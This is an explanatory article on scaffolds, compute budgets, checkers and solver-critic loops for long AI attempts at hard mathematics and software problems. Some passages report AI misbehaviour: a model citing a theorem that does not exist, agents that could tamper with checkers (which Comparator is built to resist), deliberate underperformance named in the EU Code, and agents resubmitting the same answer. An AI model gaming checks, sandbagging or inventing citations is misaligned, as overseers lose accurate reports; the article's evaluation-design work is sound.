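# Scaffolding for extended AI attempts at hard problems: how much compute and iteration they need, and how to measure it fairly

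## What an extended attempt is, and what surrounds the model

An extended attempt is a long run of an AI system on one hard problem, such as solving an open question in mathematics, writing a large piece of software or breaking into a simulated computer network. It can last for minutes or days. A language model exchanges text, often hundreds of times, with ordinary software that runs programs for it, keeps its notes and determines when the run ends. Success depends on that software and how much computation it allows, as well as on the model. *More compute, more capability*, a post by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that the institute tested could finish it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million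 would have recorded only failures.

The model itself only takes a text and continues it, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters or three quarters of an English word by the estimate in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The text the model receives is counted in input tokens, and the text it produces in output tokens. Current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills these as output.

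The context window limits the combined input and output of each call to the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models, with at most 128,000 of output. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the figures were 200,000 and 32,000. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and warns that recall gets worse as it fills. A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so it can use an earlier finding only if that finding is in the current window.

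A model alone can only produce text, so other software has to run the programs, open the files and look up the information specified in that text. That software is the scaffold, often called a harness. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold and able to act over many steps. An attempt, also called a trajectory or a trial, is one continuous run of an agent on one problem. Its budget is the limit on the run, in tokens, dollars, steps or hours. Test-time compute is the computation used while the model works on the task, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

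### One small problem, from prompt to submission

This invented problem is small enough to follow from beginning to end. The task is to sort the whole numbers from 1 to 13 into three groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum. A number may be added to itself, so 4 and 8 can't share a group. The sequence of events follows the description of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026).

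The scaffold first builds a prompt from the problem, a note that the attempt ends at 20,000 tokens, and a description of two tools, one for running a Python program and one for submitting an answer. It then sends the prompt to the model.

The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its input. Here the input is a short program that takes the numbers in order and puts each one into the first group where it fits.

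The scaffold recognises the format, runs the program on a sealed-off computer and captures what it prints. The program got stuck after sorting seven numbers into the groups {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 6} and {4}. It can't add 8 to any of them, because 8 equals 1 + 7, 2 + 6 and 4 + 4. The scaffold appends this output to the text so far and calls the model again with all of it.

Now the model has the failure in its input. It works out that the first group is filling up with odd numbers. Those can share a group, because two odd numbers never add up to an odd one, but this leaves the six even numbers for the other two groups, and no arrangement of them works. So the model writes a second program that backs up whenever it gets stuck and tries the next group instead. The scaffold runs it, gets {1, 4, 7, 10, 13}, {2, 3, 11, 12} and {5, 6, 8, 9}, appends that result and calls the model a third time.

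The model submits these groups by calling the other tool. The scaffold sends them to the checker, here a few lines of code that add up every pair, and ends the attempt if they pass. If the answer had been wrong, the scaffold could have ended the attempt anyway, or reported the error and let the model continue. The scaffold's builder chooses which it does, and the choice affects the score.

Even an attempt this small uses more tokens than its transcript contains, because the scaffold resends the transcript so far with each call. Suppose the first prompt is 600 tokens long, the model's three replies are 400, 500 and 90 tokens, and the two programs print 50 and 60. The transcript is then 1,700 tokens long, but the scaffold sends 600 tokens in the first call, 1,050 in the second and 1,610 in the third, so input and output total 4,250. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its strongest generally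 available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the attempt costs a little under seven cents. In a run with hundreds of calls, resending would account for most of the bill, so providers store the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge much less to reuse it ($0.20 per million tokens for this model). When the transcript approaches the size of the context window, the scaffold has to replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

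### Why a long run can succeed where one answer fails

A single answer can fail because the model runs out of room to do the work. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports this problem on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models used, was limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens, and on these problems the model almost always reached the limit before it had a full proof.

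Huang and Yang's remedy was to run the model in a loop. They used a second call to have the model review and improve its draft, which in effect gave it another 32,768 tokens. In a further call, the model was instructed to act only as a grader, and it listed errors and gaps. The model then revised its proof, and the cycle repeated. Huang and Yang accepted a proof only if it passed the grading step five times in a row. The loop solved five of the six problems with any of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5). Outside evaluators had each of the same models write 32 solutions per problem and choose its own best, and the models scored between 21% and 38%.

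A model can often find mistakes in a proof that it could not write correctly itself, because finding a mistake is often easier than writing a correct proof. Huang and Yang report that their grader seldom missed a serious mistake, though this is an impression from long use and they give no figures. The measured gain combines the benefit of checking and revising with the benefit of whatever extra computation the loop used, because the loop ran "some number of times" on each problem, while the baseline used exactly 32 candidates.

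Tools can give an agent new information that rereading its work cannot. In the invented example, the program's output ruled out a plan that had looked sound. An agent with hours to work can repeatedly try an approach, test it, trace the error, and abandon the approach if the error is fundamental enough. A model that has to answer at once can do none of this, however good its first idea is.

More time does not help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) with far larger token budgets than usual. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which another model grades the replies against doctors' criteria, the extra tokens barely improved the results, and models often revised a good answer into a worse one. AISI suspects that the gains are largest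 where an agent can check its own work, as in code, mathematics and computer security.

### History

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most agents still follow, in which the model writes a thought, then an action, receives an observation, and repeats. Its agent answered questions using a crude Wikipedia search. Its attempts were short by present standards, with a limit of five or seven steps depending on the question set, because more steps did not help. A common failure was that the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models many attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% when any of 250 attempts could count. The extra attempts helped because the software's own tests could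 identify the successful ones. On mathematical word problems without such a checker, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the methods for choosing among the answers improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the best way to allocate a fixed amount of compute depended on the difficulty of the question. Good allocation could lift a small model above one 14 times its size, but it helped very little on the hardest questions.

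In September 2024 part of the iteration moved inside the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy rose with the time it spent. With one sample per problem, it solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The loop outside the model still mattered. A version tuned for programming scored 213 points on the 2024 informatics olympiad with 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal line, with 10,000. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model whose thinking grew steadily longer during training without anyone prescribing it. At one point the model began to use the word "wait" far more often as it went back over its own steps. The agents of 2025 and 2026 ran reasoning models like these in loops with tools.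 Anthropic's customer interview *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes the mechanics of an agent in early 2024 as having "barely held together". By July 2026 the head of research at Cognition, which makes a software-engineering agent, had found the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. Anthropic now advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for engineering work that lasts days, with the model directing hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, that each do part of the job.

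### What a failed attempt establishes

If an agent works on a problem until its budget runs out and never submits a correct answer, we learn only that this model, with this scaffold, these tools and this budget, did not solve the problem on this occasion. A success is much more informative, because a single correct answer shows that the model can produce one, if the checker is sound. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the model might score higher with a better scaffold, better tools or a larger budget.

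McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model may fail a task just because it ran out of compute. If its success rate is still rising with compute when the evaluation stops, the final score doesn't show the most it can do. A success rate that has stopped rising doesn't show this either, because a different scaffold might raise it. McFadyen and colleagues used one plain scaffold for all their main tests and present their results as a lower bound on what models can do with simple methods. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a strong model fails a task on all of a hundred tries, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. For example, the task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

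*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a statement about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers drew out the ability. That seems right, but failures still carry information. If a model repeatedly fails a task known to be solvable, at rising budgets and in several good scaffolds, then inability becomes the best explanation, though never a certain one. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget has to be before a failure gives an evaluator much information.

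The bound also needs a clear definition of success. One success in many tries may be luck, so McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent attempts solve it. Their main scores count an attempt as successful if any submission in it is correct. In runs where the model wasn't told whether its answers were right, counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. A person who can't recognise the right answer would get the lower rate.

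Anyone who runs or judges such attempts faces two questions. The first is how much compute and iteration a hard problem needs. Known cases range from the few thousand tokens of the invented example to the roughly one billion that, according to AISI, a recent model used in rebuilding existing programs from scratch, which would have taken an engineer weeks.

Anyone who tests an agent is testing, as Anthropic puts it, "the harness and the model working together", so a difference between two scores may come from the model, the harness or the budget. Which model comes out ahead can also depend on whether they are compared per attempt or per dollar. Brown and colleagues ran several 2024 models on SWE-bench Lite in the same scaffold. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o fixed 24% and the DeepSeek model 15.9%. With five attempts per issue, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6%, and all five passes through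 the benchmark cost $10.80, compared with $39 for GPT-4o's single pass. The DeepSeek model was therefore the better value, at least for a user whose tests can tell which of the five attempts to keep.

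## Deciding what to measure and how answers will be checked

Anyone testing a model on hard problems has to decide first what the score is for. The tester may want to know the most that a well-funded group could get out of the model, what an ordinary user gets from it, or which of several models is best. Each question needs its own set-up and rule for counting a success.

### Three purposes

To find out what a well-funded group could achieve, the tester allows a large budget and many attempts, and uses the best scaffold and tools available and, if possible, a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. One success among many attempts counts, provided the group could tell which attempt had succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer network can tell, but someone who needs a proof and can't follow it may not be able to. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for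 elicitation experiments* recommends testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities" for this purpose.

To find out what a user gets, the tester runs the product as sold, with its default settings, an ordinary prompt and a budget the user would pay for. The tester scores only the answer the user ends up with.

To rank models, the tester gives them all the same problems, scaffold and budget, and reports every failure. The budget has to be large enough for some of the models to succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on open problems. Four scored zero, so nobody can rank those four from these results.

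A single score can't serve all these purposes. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. In its third round, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total, with a single query per problem. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that runs mainly on Astra but also uses Anthropic and Google models, solved nine for $1,888. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one of the five systems.

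The relevant number for a mathematician who types in a question and reads the reply is seven. For a group that can spend 50 times as much, it is nine, or ten if the group can run all five systems and recognise the right answers. None of these numbers shows whether Astra is a better model than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic entered in its own harness, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

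### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers who have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have committed to testing both for misuse by capable actors and for ordinary use. The European Commission (2025) released the Code in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. It offers companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

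Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Signatories must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. The appendix suggests adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and using fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario and "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding. A company could fall short on the first of these requirements by testing only its finished product, or on the second by testing only an elaborate private set-up. The appendix does not set a procedure for ranking models.

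It sets no amount of compute either. Appendix 3.4 calls for "adequate compute budgets" that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It also calls for engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The adequate amount of compute depends on how much the imagined attacker could spend, which the developer has to estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reported practice of eight developers with these requirements. Its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons, scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

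### Comparing the checkers

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false failure). False passes are a bigger problem in long attempts because the agent can submit many answers. Suppose a checker accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, at random. If an agent submits 100 wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Random false failures do less harm because the agent can resubmit a right answer, but resubmitting doesn't help if the checker always rejects that kind of answer.

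Even an answer key can be unreliable. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a May 2026 review in which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the main tiers of its own benchmark, FrontierMath. Open problems have no answer key, so the tester has to choose among the checkers below.

| Checker | Typical false pass | Typical false failure | Main cost |
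|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program that breaks on inputs nobody tested | A good program that violates an unstated requirement | Writing thorough tests |
| Check of a concrete object | The right number, reached by a forbidden method | An object too large for the verifier | A separate verifier for many of the problems |
| Formal proof in Lean | A proof of a mistranslated statement | A correct argument that the model can't formalise | Translating and reviewing statements |
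| Expert referees | An error that every referee misses | A correct proof that referees can't follow | Experts' time, again for every new system |
| Model as judge | A plausible gap that the judge misses | A valid proof that the judge misreads | Model calls, and expert verdicts to measure the judge against |

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the task is to recognise leap years and the tests try 2023, 2024 and 2028, a program that only checks divisibility by four will pass, even though it would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year. Tests can also reject a sound program over an unstated detail, like the file location in Anthropic's example. Tests usually run in seconds and cost almost nothing, so an agent can run them after every change.

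Some mathematical objects are also easy to check, even when they are hard to find. A Latin square of order 10 is a ten-by-ten grid in which each digit appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if overlaying them produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three mutually orthogonal squares of this size exist, but a short program could check three candidates immediately. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers can be checked in this way. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13, including six that were previously unsolved.

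Many of the HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only compute digit by digit. One is an integral whose value begins 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, and this matches the integral to 140 digits. The automatic check requires at most 20. Agreement to 20 digits isn't a proof, and a program that evaluated the integral numerically would match just as well without containing any formula. So Wang and colleagues use a language model to screen out answers that use forbidden methods. It rejected 50 numerically matching answers from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, a system that solved ten problems. They acknowledge that the screening model can also wrongly accept or reject an answer.

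Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and has since grown to 50. Each problem has its own verifier program. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the verifier runs the proposed algorithm on a few large numbers for which nobody has a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works, but not proof. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could have missed correct solutions.

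The object may also not exist, or may be too large to check. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form, which is 5 to 20 of the 50. A perfect solver would therefore score between 60% and 90%. A model that solved 15 problems would score 30%, but it would have solved between a third and a half of the solvable ones. Since nobody knows which problems are unsolvable, failure on any one problem is weak evidence about the model. Epoch AI also withdraws problems once someone has solved them, and says that the collection therefore can't provide a score for comparing models. It is better suited to finding out whether any AI system can solve problems of a given difficulty.

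Most open problems ask for a proof, not an object that can be checked directly. Proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a Lean proof of either a conjecture or its negation, so an agent can still succeed when the conjecture is false. The weak point is the translation of the problem into Lean. In earlier work by another group, an agent attempted an Erdős problem about "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third.

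A mathematician therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI announced ten results in August. OpenAI released 372 more results in October, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom personally reviewed the 18 statements that software had translated. A correct argument can also fail in Lean if it relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, because the agent then has to rebuild them within its budget.

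Referees can read an ordinary written proof without translation. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten problems, each for up to 24 hours without human help. A technical fault lost one answer, leaving 39 submissions. Thirty expert referees graded them, two or three to a submission, without knowing which system had written which. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Across all four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. A passing proof could still contain mistakes, because a mistake counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and saw no need to check the correction.

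On a problem in geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. A reader who trusted the citation would have accepted the proof. Checking proofs this carefully took a two-day meeting at Harvard, and the organisers need new reports whenever they test another system. In the third round, an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring takes the burden of reading wrong proofs into account, and warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate.

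A model can judge a written proof at a fraction of the cost of expert review, but testers have to measure its mistakes against experts' verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a judge on 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to First Proof problems, with 15 votes on each solution. Rejecting a proof after one negative vote catches more invalid proofs than waiting for ten, but also rejects more valid ones. In an alternative procedure, the judge first proposes specific errors, then votes on whether each is substantial, and the proof is rejected if any one error gets enough votes.

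*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referees' reports into a test for model judges, but kept only submissions on which the referees agreed. That probably makes the test easier than real grading, where experts disagree about some proofs. Software faults can also cause false failures. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three model judges, two of which found real flaws in a proof. The third returned a technical error, which the software stored as a rejection, so the record looked unanimous. The proof was wrong anyway, but the same fault would have counted against a correct one.

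### How a checker can resist cheating

An agent can also pass by interfering with the check, for example by altering the question or the software that produces the verdict. Comparator, the checker in *FrontierMath Erdős*, comes from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and its design assumes that the submitter is trying to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the protections, which work in this order:

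1. The agent works in one sealed-off environment and Comparator runs in another, with a clean copy of Lean and its library. Neither has network access. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so it makes no difference what the agent has changed on its own side.
2. Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately, in isolation. This matters because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. The isolated area has very limited permission to write files, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it.
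3. It checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and that every definition behind the statement is unchanged. Otherwise an agent could prove an easier theorem, or keep the wording and change what a word means.
4. It checks the axioms, the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. It permits only Lean's three standard ones. An agent that assumes the result, or leaves a gap in the proof, introduces another axiom and fails.
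5. It replays the whole proof through the kernel from the beginning, and relies on nothing from the agent's own compilation, in case the submission avoided the kernel's check there.

The tester still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation software. Comparator also can't check whether the trusted statement faithfully represents the original problem. Part of the design can be used with other checkers. For example, a tester can keep unit tests in a separate environment and take only the finished program from the agent, but a program that works only on the tested inputs will still pass.

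### Contamination and new ideas

A model can pass a sound check without solving the problem, by reproducing a solution from its training data or finding one online. First Proof guards against this contamination by using unpublished problems. For the second round, contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through services that retained no data. Abouzaid and colleagues then tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two that followed quickly from published results.

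Related work can still supply much of a solution. One of the ten problems was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands. Richard Schwartz had worked on the original conjecture for about four years and solved it in a published paper. Three of the four systems solved the variant by adapting his proof, and two of those copied even its labels without citing the paper. Adapting the proof took more than simple recall, but it gives little evidence about whether the systems could have found the main idea themselves.

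Once the organisers publish the solutions, an agent may find them online or recall them from its model's training data. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reused the second-round problems with web search switched off, which prevents lookup but not recall.

An open problem should have no complete solution to copy, but it may be listed as open only because the person who keeps the list doesn't know of one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had actually found existing papers. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Problems can also be solved by others during a study. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that other researchers published solutions to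 two of its problems while the paper was in preparation. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, testers can leave out any conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest.

Even a correct solution to a truly open problem may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem can sometimes be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked. The Lean kernel can't detect this, so experts have to read the proof and compare it with earlier work. In First Proof's second round, the referees did this. They agreed that one system had correctly solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, and were impressed that its proof took a different route from the human one.

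## Building the loop: plan, act, check and revise

Once the tester has chosen a problem and a checker, somebody has to write the scaffold. Most current scaffolds contain some version of this loop:

1. Put the task, the tools and the budget into the prompt.
2. Have the model write a plan, and save it.
3. Call the model for its next action, and run that action with a tool.
4. Add the result to the transcript. If the budget has run out, go to step 9.
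5. Check the work so far: run tests, compile the proof or ask a critic.
6. If the work is unfinished or faulty, go back to step 3 and revise it. If the whole approach looks hopeless, restart from step 2.
7. If the work passes, submit it to the checker.
8. If the checker rejects it, add a prompt to continue and go back to step 3.
9. Stop, and keep the accepted answer or, failing that, the best candidate.

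The agent runs the check in step 5 and can repeat it as often as the budget allows. The checker in step 7 gives the final verdict, which some set-ups never show the agent. In the simplest scaffolds, the model decides what to try, when to revise and when to submit.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a loop of this kind, built at Meta for writing proofs in Lean. The agent makes small edits to a single file, and after each edit Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and the goals still to prove. When the agent submits, or reaches a set number of turns, a separate program compares the proof with the original statement. If that program rejects the proof, another model call summarises what the agent has proved, what failed and which known lemmas look useful, and the agent continues from the same file. The longest successful attempt went through 1,123 of these summaries. With an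 inexpensive DeepSeek model, adding the summary step raised the number of problems solved from 554 to 598, out of 672 from the Putnam undergraduate competition.

### What each part is for

A saved plan, often a to-do list, lets an agent check what remains after a detour, when tool output has filled its transcript. There is little evidence that this helps, though. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) ran models on 100 open conjectures about integer sequences, both in a plain loop and in one with a to-do list, persistent memory, subagents and a longer prompt. The additions made no difference to accuracy. However, all four were added together, so harm from one could have cancelled a benefit from another. A single proof may also need less bookkeeping than a large program.

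The plain loop in that study has three tools: a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining time and tokens. The third lets the agent pace itself, so that it can explore a doubtful idea while most of its budget remains and should write up what it has near the end. But an agent told it has $200 may spend its first $50 differently from one told it has only $50. As Adamczewski notes, the success rate at the $50 mark of a longer run is therefore an imperfect estimate of the success rate of a $50 run.

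To act, the agent also needs tools for looking things up. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's library search, its ability to test fragments of a proof and its display of definitions, the score fell from 69 to 49 on 100 Putnam problems and from 63 to 49 on 100 harder algebra problems. Restoring any one search tool, or the ability to test fragments, recovered most of the loss.

After the agent submits an answer, a continuation prompt sends it back to work. McFadyen and colleagues used a prompt that asks the model to consider whether its approach is likely to be correct, then to "either refine your previous answer or try a substantially different approach". The second option is meant for an agent that would otherwise keep polishing a hopeless answer. A model may also give up on a problem because it knows the problem is open. The h1 prompts forbid this and instruct the model that writes the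 summaries not to endorse a decision to give up. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with these prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, at the same cap of $150 per attempt. The longer prompts also explain the tools and the rules, so the instructions to persist may not account for the whole gain.

A model can stop early even when its prompt tells it to continue, unless the scaffold prevents it. Moalla and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same prompt and Lean tools as the h1 loop, but it could still end a run without checking its proof or quit after a proof failed. The h1 loop prevents this by starting another round after every failed proof until the budget runs out.

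An agent that must keep working may resubmit the same answer in different words. McFadyen and colleagues added a guard against this. When an agent made three or more submissions in a row with no other tool use between them, a small model judged whether they meant the same thing, and the scaffold ended the attempt if they did. On FrontierMath, where agents compute a lot between answers, the guard also counted submissions separated by other work. When agents received no verdicts, the guard ended 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 94% on FrontierMath. A larger token limit alone would therefore have done little for most attempts on these two benchmarks. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, the guard ended about 66% of attempts, and the rest ran out of tokens. The guard is imperfect, because the small model may be stricter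 on some kinds of answer than on others.

The right stopping rule depends on whether success can be checked during the attempt. If the scaffold receives the checker's verdicts, it can stop at the first accepted answer. Otherwise it has to rely on a weaker signal, such as an exhausted budget, repeated answers or a critic's approval. Letting the model decide when to stop is riskier still, because a model that mistakes a flawed proof for a correct one will leave most of its budget unused.

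### Planners, executors and subagents

A model that alternates between planning and acting in a simple loop can lose track of its plan. *QED* (2026), which presents an open-source system for research-level proofs, reports that models abandoned their strategies midway through hard problems. The system therefore has a mode that separates planning a proof from carrying it out. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tests a simple version of this design on general office-style tasks. The model first writes a plan without access to tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools.

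A plan written before anyone has attempted the problem may rest on a false assumption, so the agent carrying it out needs a way to report the error. *LEVER* (2026) describes a system for Lean in which a planner writes an informal proof and passes it to every later agent. These agents split the theorem into smaller goals and prove them separately. An agent can report that a goal seems false instead of continuing to look for a proof.

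Subagents help when the work is too large for one context window or too slow for one agent. The main agent assigns them parts of the job and gets back the results, so their dead ends don't fill its own context window. The largest case so far is OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours, according to Moalla and colleagues.

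When agents share results, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system called Danus, in which parallel workers add to a shared graph of facts and a separate model reviews the entries. This review lowers the risk, but a model can still approve a false lemma that Lean would reject.

### Solver and critic

A critic is a model call that looks for faults in a draft so that the solver can repair them. Self-Refine and Reflexion established this pattern in 2023. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and in Reflexion, it writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt before trying again. In 2025, Huang and Yang solved five of six Olympiad problems with a pipeline whose critic had much stricter instructions. It had to check every step and report all faults without fixing any. A critic that fixes a proof while checking it might end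 up judging its own version instead of the solver's.

The instructions distinguish two kinds of fault. A "critical error", such as a false inference or a wrong calculation, breaks the chain of logic. A "justification gap" is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. After finding a critical error, the critic skips everything that depends on the faulty step but still checks the independent parts of the proof.

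Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same pattern to research, with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with solving four Erdős problems autonomously, and six of the ten problems in First Proof's first round.

*QED* adds two precautions. The solver and the critic work in separate contexts, because sharing one led to circular reasoning. The solver must also mark the key original step of its proof, and the critic enforces this, because models tended to skip the hardest part and elaborate the easy ones. In one test with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the critic accepted 17 of 214 proofs, so it was strict but not necessarily accurate.

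### A proof that gets worse and passes

This invented example shows how a critic can fail. The solver has to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. It may assume that √2 and √3 are each irrational. The critic follows instructions like those of Huang and Yang.

In round 1, the solver argues that √2 + √3 is irrational because √2 and √3 are both irrational. The critic correctly reports this as a critical error, because two irrational numbers can have a rational sum, as √2 and −√2 do.

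In round 2, the solver takes a different route. Suppose that √2 + √3 equals a fraction r. Squaring both sides gives 5 + 2√6 = r², so √6 = (r² − 5)/2, which is also a fraction. But √6 is irrational, so r cannot exist. The critic confirms the algebra and, again correctly, reports a justification gap, because the proof doesn't explain why √6 is irrational.

In round 3, the solver adds the missing reason by stating that √6 equals √2 × √3 and that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. The critic sees that the step now has a reason, agrees that √6 is irrational and approves the proof, which the scaffold then submits.

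The new reason is false, because √2 and √8 are both irrational but √2 × √8 = 4. The solver introduces the error in its third draft, when it answers a fair objection with an invented rule much like the one that failed in round 1. The critic misses the error because it checks only the conclusion, which is true, and not the rule. The second draft was incomplete but contained nothing false, so the last revision made the proof worse, yet the critic approved it.

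A sound repair takes two sentences. If √6 = p/q in lowest terms, then p² = 6q², so p is even. Writing p = 2s gives 2s² = 3q², so q is also even, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

Whether asking the critic again helps depends on how independent its mistakes are. If it misses this flaw one time in five and each reading is independent, the flawed proof would pass five readings in a row, as Huang and Yang require, only once in 3,125 tries. But if the critic tends to accept any reason offered for a true conclusion, it will probably make the same mistake all five times. Telling it to test every general rule on an example would be more likely to catch the flaw. Lean would certainly reject the step, because the solver would have to prove the rule and no proof exists.

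### Why revision needs a way to tell better from worse

Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and each revision has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 20% chance of making a right answer wrong. After one revision, its accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. A weaker model that starts at 30%, with the same revision probabilities, would rise to 38%. If both keep revising, both approach 50%.

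In general, if each revision has a probability f of fixing a wrong answer and b of breaking a right one, the long-run success rate is f/(f + b), however good the first draft was. A reliable checker makes b zero, since the scaffold keeps any answer that passes. The model that began at 60% is then right 68% of the time after one revision, and its success rate approaches 100% with further revisions as long as it has some chance of fixing each wrong answer. In real models these probabilities aren't constant, and on a hard enough problem f may be zero.

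Self-correction is called intrinsic when the model criticises and revises its answer without tools, human help or any information about whether the answer is right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds the earlier evidence mixed and warns that gains made with outside feedback don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Reflexion, for example, relied on signals such as labels that mark an answer as right or wrong, as *What Am I Missing?* (2026) points out. Some gains may not come from criticism, so a fair test compares revision with a majority vote over several independent answers.

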